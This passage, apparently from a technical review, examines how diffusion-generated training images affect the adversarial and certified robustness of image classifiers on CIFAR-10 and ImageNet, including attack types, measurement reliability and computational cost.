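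For the ResNet-152, the gain shrank from 2.3 points to 0.9 when training was twice as long, so longer training could have produced part of the gain that the images gave at 100 epochs. The smaller ResNet-50 gained almost nothing, which fits Gowal and colleagues' view that a network needs spare capacity to benefit from imperfect images. Sehwag and colleagues found a similarly small gain on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64×64 pixels, from 28.1% to 28.4% at a limit of 2/255. If generated images make up for a shortage of photographs, we would expect small gains on ImageNet, which is more than twenty times the size of CIFAR-10.

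The 2026 gains are too large to be chance, since robust accuracy varied by at most 0.44 points across three runs of each network. However, both networks started from DINOv3, weights trained on a very large collection of outside photographs, so the comparison measures what generated images add to a network that has already learned from far more than ImageNet. This pretraining matters more than the generated images. A ViT-B/16 trained from scratch, apparently with the same generated images, reached 48.06%, almost seven points below the pretrained one. Huang, Chen and Lin did not train a network from scratch without generated images, so their results do not show how much the images would help a network that has seen only ImageNet.

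The networks given generated images may also have trained for longer. Every network in the 2026 comparison trained for 100 epochs, so if an epoch included the generated images as well as the originals, these networks trained about four times as long. However, Huang, Chen and Lin give a single figure of about 20 minutes per ImageNet epoch, which suggests that the epochs were equally long. Part of the gain could also come from preventing robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues found to be severe on ImageNet.

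On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, Sehwag and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 60.2% to 63.4% with plain adversarial training, and from 61.2% to 62.7% with TRADES. These experiments all use photographs, so they cannot show whether generated data would protect a classifier of medical scans, text or sound. Shidani and colleagues ran an experiment on brain scans but measured only ordinary error. Huang, Chen and Lin leave other kinds of data to future work.

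### Attacks the network did not train for

A network trained against ℓ∞ attacks may still be vulnerable to ℓ2 attacks, which limit only the total change. An ImageNet picture of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ℓ2 change of length 2, spread evenly, would move each value by only 1.3/255, well within the training limit of 4/255. But an attacker can concentrate the same change on fewer values and move those far beyond that limit.

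Huang, Chen and Lin tested ℓ∞-trained networks under both kinds of attack. The ℓ2 limit was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 2 on ImageNet.

| Network, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | Generated images | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | none | 55.27% | 62.28% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 63.35% | 66.70% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 67.31% | 70.25% |
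| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 70.69% | 69.78% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | none | 49.40% | 40.01% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 4 million | 54.34% | 43.54% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | none | 51.62% | 53.26% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 4 million | 54.88% | 50.75% |

On CIFAR-10, a million generated images came with a gain of eight points under the ℓ∞ attack but only about four under the ℓ2 attack, although the two networks compared also differ in depth and training length. The WRN-70-16 was over three points better than the best WRN-28-10 under the ℓ∞ attack but slightly worse under the ℓ2 attack. Some of the progress on the standard benchmark is therefore specific to the attack it uses.

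On ImageNet, generated images raised the ConvNeXt-B's accuracy under the ℓ2 attack by 3.5 points but lowered the ViT-B/16's by 2.5. The ViT-B/16's accuracy with generated images had a standard deviation of about one point across three runs, so the drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Aligning the same network with a diffusion model's internal features raised its accuracy to 55.81%, more than making up for the drop.

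Generated images help much more consistently when the network trains against ℓ2 attacks. With a million DDPM images, Gowal and colleagues raised the accuracy of a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-10 from 74.50% to 78.31% at an ℓ2 limit of 128/255 (about 0.5). Sehwag and colleagues gained 6.7 points with a ResNet-18 at the same limit, and 5.7 points on CIFAR-100. The choice of training attack still matters more than the images. Gowal and colleagues' WRN-28-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks with a million generated images, had 77.37% accuracy, compared with 66.70% for the ℓ∞-trained one in the table.

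Blur, snow, compression and other common corruptions differ from attacks because they are not designed to fool the network. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) adds a random amount of noise to a training photograph, then removes it with a single step of a diffusion model trained without extra data. On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test photographs, this raised accuracy at the highest severity from 17.87% to 20.87% for a ResNet-50 and from 50.75% to 52.78% for a ViT-B/16. Accuracy on uncorrupted photographs fell by 0.2 points or less.

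Some of the altered images no longer matched their labels. With heavy noise, for example, a picture of a dog could end up looking like a building. Sastry and colleagues found that this did little harm, because such images were visibly poor and the classifier learned to be less confident about them. But they used ordinary training and altered existing photographs, so their results are only indirect evidence about adversarial training with newly generated images. Attacks that rotate or recolour an image, or paste a patch onto it, usually exceed both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 limits, so accuracy within those limits does not guarantee accuracy against these attacks.

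### Certified accuracy

The 7.6-point gain that Sehwag and colleagues obtained with randomised smoothing did not depend on a large network. Their ResNet-18 reached 64.6% with generated images. This is slightly more than Carmon and colleagues' WRN-28-10, a much larger network, reached with extra photographs.

Smoothing relies on random samples, so its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, and each image needs many passes through the network. Later studies mostly limit the network's Lipschitz constant K instead, which gives a certain guarantee from a single pass. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, state the rule. No ℓ2 change up to length ε can alter the answer if the score of the chosen class exceeds every other score by more than

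$$\sqrt2\,K\varepsilon$$

With K = 1 and the usual limit, ε = 36/255, the lead must exceed 0.2. This is a mild test, because on CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.65/255.

The table gives each study's best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without generated images. SortNet and ℓ∞-dist Net use other designs, which certify against ℓ∞ changes directly.

| Network | Limit | Without generated images | With generated images |
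|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |
| GloroNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |
| LOT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |
| CHORD LiResNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| LipShiFT | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The first four rows come from *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, in which Altstidl and colleagues used the EDM images that Wang and colleagues had released. Their largest gain on CIFAR-10, 5.28 points, is for a SortNet trained without dropout. Dropout is a regulariser that switches off random parts of a network during training. It helped SortNet when there were no generated images, so the fairer comparison is with the best SortNet that used dropout, which reduces the gain to 2.1 points. On CIFAR-100, the SortNet without dropout gained more, rising from 9.20% to 17.28%, but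 Altstidl and colleagues did not report a version with dropout.

Generated images act partly as a regulariser, but they do more than stop robust overfitting. In these certified networks, accuracy at the end of training was always within half a point of its peak, so there was almost no robust overfitting to prevent. Altstidl and colleagues found that the gain was larger for networks with a wider gap between training and test accuracy on clean images. Removing dropout from SortNet widened this gap from 4 points to 13, and the network then gained more from generated images. Increasing the number of generated images from one million to ten million made little difference.

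The benefit also varied by network. The images raised LOT's accuracy on unaltered test images by almost five points but hardly changed the distance over which its answers were provably stable. For SortNet, accuracy on unaltered images stayed about the same, but that distance grew.

Hu and colleagues have another explanation for the gain, based on what happened when they varied the mixture of real and generated images.

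| Real to generated images in each batch | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Certified accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 to 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 to 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

They noticed that training accuracy rose faster on generated images, and concluded that these images help because they are easier to classify on average. A network with a small Lipschitz constant has trouble fitting even its training set, and uses much of its capacity on unusual photographs and ones near the boundary between classes. A higher share of easy images leaves more capacity for learning a robust boundary. If so, the generator doesn't need to add information or even produce especially realistic images.

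This conflicts somewhat with the finding of Altstidl and colleagues, who saw the largest gains in networks that fitted their training images much better than new ones. Both effects may be present, since Hu and colleagues added large layers to their network to increase its capacity. Their evidence for easiness is also indirect, because they did not test whether equally easy photographs would work as well. That test would separate the effect of easiness from the effect of having more images.

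On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy from 35.0% to 38.3%, but they both changed the architecture and added two million generated images, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) avoids this problem on smaller datasets by comparing several types of layer with the same generated images.

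Generated images also help more recent networks. With them, the certified network in *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025), which is based on vision transformers, gained two points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100. For the much larger networks in *LipNeXt* (2026), with up to billions of weights, clean accuracy kept rising with size while certified accuracy began to fall. The researchers added generated images to correct this and reported that the networks used them effectively.

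According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about five points of certified accuracy. At that rate, going from 50,000 images to 50 million, or about ten doublings, would add about 50 points. No study has come close to that gain with generated images, so either the trend flattens or a generated image improves accuracy much less than a new photograph does.

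### How far to trust the measurements

Training photographs mined from the web can include test images. When Uesato and colleagues removed near-copies of test images, their results fell by up to two points. A generator trained only on the benchmark's training set is not exposed to the test images. It could reproduce one only if the training set already contained a near-copy, which would help the network even without generated images.

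Models pretrained on outside photographs could leak information about the test images. Hu and colleagues removed doubtful generated images with a classifier pretrained on 940 million photographs, some of which may resemble test images. But the classifier only scored images, and removing the lowest-scoring fifth added 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100 with EDM images. In the ImageNet experiments of Huang, Chen and Lin, the networks trained with and without generated images started from the same pretrained weights, so a leak would have raised both figures.

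Diffusion models may also memorise some of their training images. Copies would waste part of the generated set but would contain no information about the test images, so memorisation is more likely to reduce the gain than to exaggerate it. Gowal and colleagues found that DDPM images were no closer to training images than to test images, although their check could have missed a small share of copies. Training on generated images alone also often beats training on the originals alone, which suggests that the generators do more than copy. Altstidl and colleagues saw this with both of the certified networks they tested, and Hu and colleagues gained six points this way on CIFAR-10.

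Few groups repeat their runs often enough to measure small effects. Altstidl and colleagues warn that changing the random seed or slightly adjusting the settings can move certified accuracy by half a point to a point. Without repeated runs, differences of that size between methods mean little, including the 0.86-point gain on ImageNet in 2021 and especially the 0.3-point gain of Sehwag and colleagues. Gains of six to nine points on CIFAR-10 are large enough to escape this doubt.

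Researchers have also compared methods on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for years, which favours networks that happen to suit those images. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 70% has a standard error of about 0.46 points. If the 98 networks Bunzel counted on RobustBench were equally good and their errors independent, the best would appear about 1.2 points better than it is. Networks tend to fail on the same images, which makes the effect smaller, but unpublished trials make it larger. Gowal and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing checkpoints on a separate set of 1,024 images. This bias could easily decide which network ranks first, but it cannot account for most of the gain from generated images.

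A better attack than AutoAttack might still lower the measured accuracies, so Gowal and colleagues checked their best CIFAR-10 network for signs of this. The first of AutoAttack's four attacks left 68.46% accuracy, the second lowered it to 66.13%, and the other two together removed only another 0.02 points. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, fooled the network on no image where the other attacks had failed, so the network's robustness was probably not just a result of obscured gradients. Adding MultiTargeted to the tests gave 66.10%. Under MultiTargeted, the gain that Uesato and colleagues measured had shrunk from five points to less than one. Gowal and colleagues included this attack when testing networks trained with and without generated images, and the WRN-28-10 still gained 6.3 points from the images.

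AutoAttack can greatly overestimate the robustness of randomised classifiers. Yagoda and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, which depend on random noise, and reported 46.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. When Huang, Chen and Lin used an attack that averages over the noise, accuracy fell to 17.3%. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers. The adversarially trained networks in the main comparisons use no randomness once trained, so this failure does not affect them.

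Certified gains are the best evidence against the concern that attacks miss some failures, but they are available only for weaker networks or much smaller perturbation limits. At the standard limit of 8/255, SortNet's certified accuracy of 41.78% is over 30 points below the AutoAttack accuracy of the leading networks. Nobody knows how much of that difference comes from the restrictions on certified designs and how much from undiscovered attacks. AutoAttack can also understate robustness, because it counts as failures some altered images that people can no longer recognise.

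### The cost in computation

Generated images need not make training longer, since they can replace some repeats of the original images. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for 400 epochs in 2.5 hours and a WRN-70-16 in six hours, on 32 Google TPU cores. These times exclude training the generator and producing the images.

The best results require much more computation because they combine generated images with far longer training. Huang, Chen and Lin report two minutes per CIFAR epoch on four H100 processors, so a run of 2,000 epochs takes almost three days, or about 270 processor-hours. Their ImageNet runs of 100 epochs take about 130 processor-hours each, excluding pretraining done by others. Aligning the classifier with a diffusion model adds about 13% to the ImageNet training time. All their experiments, including evaluations and early trials, took about 6,000 processor-hours.

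According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, training the leading CIFAR-10 network, which has 74% robust accuracy, takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. One leading 2024 processor would need about four weeks to do this, at the speed implied by Bartoldson and colleagues' estimate for reaching human performance.
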